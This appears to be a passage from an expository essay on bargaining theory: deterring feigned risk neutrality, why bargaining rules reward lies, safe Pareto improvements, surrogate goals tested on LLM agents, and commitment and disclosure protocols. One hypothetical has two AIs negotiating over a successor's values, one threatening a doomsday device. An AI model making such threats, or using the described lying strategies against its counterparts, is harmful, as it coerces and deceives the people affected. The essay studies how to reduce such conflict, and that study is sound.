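A responder also has to see the demand accurately. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who sees only a noisy signal of the other side's demand. Conflict sometimes follows even though each side knows the other's preferences, and the risk grows as the signal gets noisier. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive demands as long as the other side sees the same signal, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. A contender that punishes a rival for secretly building up its forces therefore has reason to show the rival what it has detected.

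### When refusal means catastrophe

If breakdown would be ruinous, A needs to refuse only very rarely. Suppose a fair settlement gives A 60 units and B 40, B demands 50, and a catastrophe would cost each 10,000. If A refuses about one time in a thousand, that is enough to cancel B's gain of 10 units.

Even with this response, A loses a lot if B makes the demand anyway. A loses another 10 units on average from the chance of catastrophe, as much as from the concession itself. A party that responded this way to 100 such demands would have almost a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

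Refusing one time in a thousand is still enough for A to deter a sane party from posing as a madman, because the pretender fears ruin. If B really regarded ruin as no worse than getting nothing, A would have to refuse one time in five to make the demand unprofitable, and would lose about 2,000 units on average. At the lower refusal rate, a true madman usually gets his extra 10 units, but sane parties gain nothing by copying him.

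To set this rate, A has to know roughly what a sane B would lose. If A has no idea, one suggestion is never to give in, but that is dangerous if refusal could be catastrophic. A must also convince B that it would refuse. A government would have trouble persuading anyone, including its own voters, that it would roll a thousand-sided die and start a disaster if the wrong number came up.

### Why some lie always pays

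Yudkowsky's rule sometimes wastes the stake on purpose. Armstrong had shown in *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper* that a rule that never wastes anything must reward some lies. His proof covers procedures that choose an outcome, possibly a lottery, based on two parties' declared preferences. These procedures never pick an outcome if another would be better for both parties, and they treat the parties alike when their positions are mirror images.

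The table gives two situations with five options each. Each pair of numbers is the option's utility to X and then to Y.

| Option | First situation, truth | First situation, Y lies | Second situation, truth | Second situation, X lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.40 |
| Q | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| R | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |
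| S | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| T | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If both parties are honest, the procedure must choose P in the first situation, giving each 0.95, and R in the second, giving each 0.55. Suppose Y understates the value of P in the first situation, or X overstates the value of P and Q in the second. Either lie produces the same declarations, so the procedure must choose the same outcome in both cases. Its only efficient choices are P, S, T, or a lottery between S and P or between P and T.

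If the outcome includes any chance of S, Y gains by lying, because S is worth 1 to Y and P is really worth 0.95. If the outcome is P, T or a lottery between them, X gains by lying, because X really gets at least 0.60 instead of 0.55. An equal split of a single good avoids the problem by ignoring what the parties declare, but Armstrong's result is about procedures that have to handle any set of options.

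A party can gain a lot by lying. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, notes that a liar who knows the other side's preferences and can declare anything can steer the Nash solution to any outcome that both sides prefer to breakdown. In the running example, B could get nearly 60 units by claiming that anything less would be worse than the contest. If both parties lie this way, bargaining usually breaks down.

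In a later post, *Lying in Negotiations, a Maximally Bad Problem*, Armstrong extends the argument to every bargaining rule and adds that a rule isn't safe just because it wastes something. The only safe rules he could find were variants of tossing a coin and letting the winner decide everything. He suggests partial remedies, including examining the opponent's code or history, hiding one's own preferences and dealing with many partners at once. Hiding A's preferences would hamper the liar who wants nearly 60 units, but not a B that feigns risk neutrality, because that lie benefits B whatever A's preferences are.

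Another line of work tries to remove the reward for threats. In some theories of how players who can pay each other should divide their gains, a player gets more by inventing better ways to hurt the others. The ROSE value, proposed in a 2022 post on an AI forum, is a division that stays the same if the players acquire new powers to destroy one another's gains. One commenter described a baker who will throw away a loaf he has already baked if he can't sell it. Under the ROSE value he gets about a cent for it, because threatening to waste the loaf earns him nothing. To get more, he has to agree on a price before he buys the flour.

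The proposal is unfinished. Its inventor found cases in which conditional threats still worked. Some games also have several ROSE values, so the players would have to bargain over which to use. Finally, the calculation starts from the players' true preferences, so it doesn't stop B from feigning an attitude to risk.

### Making breakdown less costly

If the parties can't prevent every breakdown, they might agree to make breakdowns less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Such changes are appealing because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published an agenda for studying them in April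 2026.

One option is a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed. This works only if Alice believes that the agent will treat the two threats alike.

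Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly harmless one. Training a model to adopt the goal worked much better than instructing it to. Another successful method used separate prompts to detect the harmless threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation. Separating the steps matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. This method also had the fewest side effects. The trained models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, and the experiments tested the agent under threat, not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

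Another kind replaces a real conflict with a simulated one. The parties make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they honour the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a milder version, in which two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. The agenda cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

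Either side may bluff about its strength in a simulated war, just as it may when shares are set by the odds of winning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) adds that the parties may want different improvements, since each would prefer one that gives it the whole prize.

### Does cheaper breakdown invite the pose?

Agreeing to honour a simulated contest that destroys nothing can make the pose more attractive. If A and B do so, their fallback is an even chance of all 100 units, which is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. When they bargain again from this fallback, an honest B gets about 37 units under the Nash solution, while a B that passes for risk-neutral still gets 50. The reward for the pose is therefore about 13 units, up from 11.5 with a real contest. B also loses less if the pose fails, so it gains from posing if A gives in a little over half the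 time, compared with at least two thirds of the time with a real contest.

A more careful design avoids this. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies such a design to a game of chicken. The players first commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result of a symbolic game, then choose "dare" or "swerve" in that game.

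| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, one swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If both players dare, for example, they draw lots and crash only five times in 12. Neither player does worse than before. In both games, a player should dare if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six, so the agreement gives neither player a new reason to dare. It also works if each player claims, sincerely or not, to expect the other to swerve.

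Players can still change their behaviour before the game begins. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes two tests. A party passes the first, "participation independence", if it makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. It passes the second, "foreknowledge independence", if it makes the demands it would have made had it known in advance that the counterpart would not join. A party could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 units from everyone because it expects most rivals to join, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected none to.

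Failing the second test would be hard to detect, because it could show up in years of decisions about weapons, alliances or the training of AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether a party needs to pass this test. If passing is necessary, it is more likely that surrogate goals work only when a party adopts them before making other commitments. An AI agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Someone who sets the demands before the agent has the goal, knowing that the goal will deflect the threats, has less reason to moderate them.

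Not every published scheme guards against this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies parties that bargain through computer programs that can read one another's code. If the programs would otherwise clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, each party wants to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the better outcome unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the problem, but nobody has yet confirmed this formally.

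### Disclosure and delay

The parties could also expose poses by showing each other what they really want and can do. If B can prove its attitude to risk but doesn't, A can infer that B is probably cautious, because a truly risk-neutral B would want to provide proof. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if A isn't sure that B can prove anything, or if disclosure would also reveal something that A could exploit.

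Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which the risk of exploitation prevents disclosure. One country offers another a share of some territory without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point and make a sneak attack possible, so a strong country refuses to admit them. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the strong country goes to war.

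Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that a party disclose its secrets only to a party that has made a matching commitment. Each country submits a device that reveals the country's secrets and carries out the agreed settlement if the other country's device will do the same. If the other country submits anything else, the device reveals nothing and punishes that country. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible settlement that gives each side at least what it could secure while being punished, including settlements that waste nothing.

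This shows what is possible but doesn't predict what the parties would choose. Many settlements pass the test, so the parties still have to bargain over which one their devices will carry out, and a cautious B might hold out for 50 units before submitting a device. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present system can make itself as transparent as the theory requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that the parties' commitments may be incompatible. Companies and governments would also worry that a rival could copy a model it was allowed to inspect.

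A simpler approach is to wait before commitments become binding. Under one proposed protocol, anyone can announce a commitment but has a fixed period in which to cancel it. Suppose that in a game of chicken Alice throws out her steering wheel one second after the start, and Bob throws out his a second later without having seen her do it. The protocol returns both wheels after a minute. Before then, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment. Because Bob committed second, he can make his decision depend on Alice's and cancel only if she keeps hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob cancels his and swerves.

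The seal prevents a new race to announce a final decision. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so Alice cannot safely tell Bob that her mind is made up. The delay also gives Alice time to investigate whether Bob has been bluffing.

The protocol prevents the crash but still rewards whoever commits first. Bob can, however, use the waiting period to offer Alice a deal that is better for both of them. He could also dare anyway in the hope of frightening her. The biggest difficulty is getting everyone to use the protocol, since a party that can commit outside it has no need to wait. Two governments could agree to a waiting period more easily for formal steps, such as leaving a treaty, than for secret ones.

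### Trusting that a concession ends the matter

Waiting and disclosure don't help a party that expects further demands after it concedes. The problem McManus described with a mad leader's promises of peace can also arise between sane parties. If each concession of 10 units has an even chance of bringing another demand of the same size, A should expect to concede 20 units in all. Di Giovanni and Clifton note that Fearon's explanations of war include rivals' inability to bind themselves to a peaceful alternative. A contender that will be much stronger in two years may be unable to convince anyone that it won't reopen the settlement then.

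The party resisting a pose has to offer reassurance too. If B admits that it is not risk-neutral, A learns that B would accept anything above 20 units. If B expects A to use this against it, dropping the pose is worth little more to B than the contest, so B will keep posing even if A hardly ever gives in. If B can count on 38.5 units after admitting the truth, it will drop the pose once A gives in less than two thirds of the time. A can provide this assurance by committing to the 38.5 before B answers, so that B's answer can't lower the offer.
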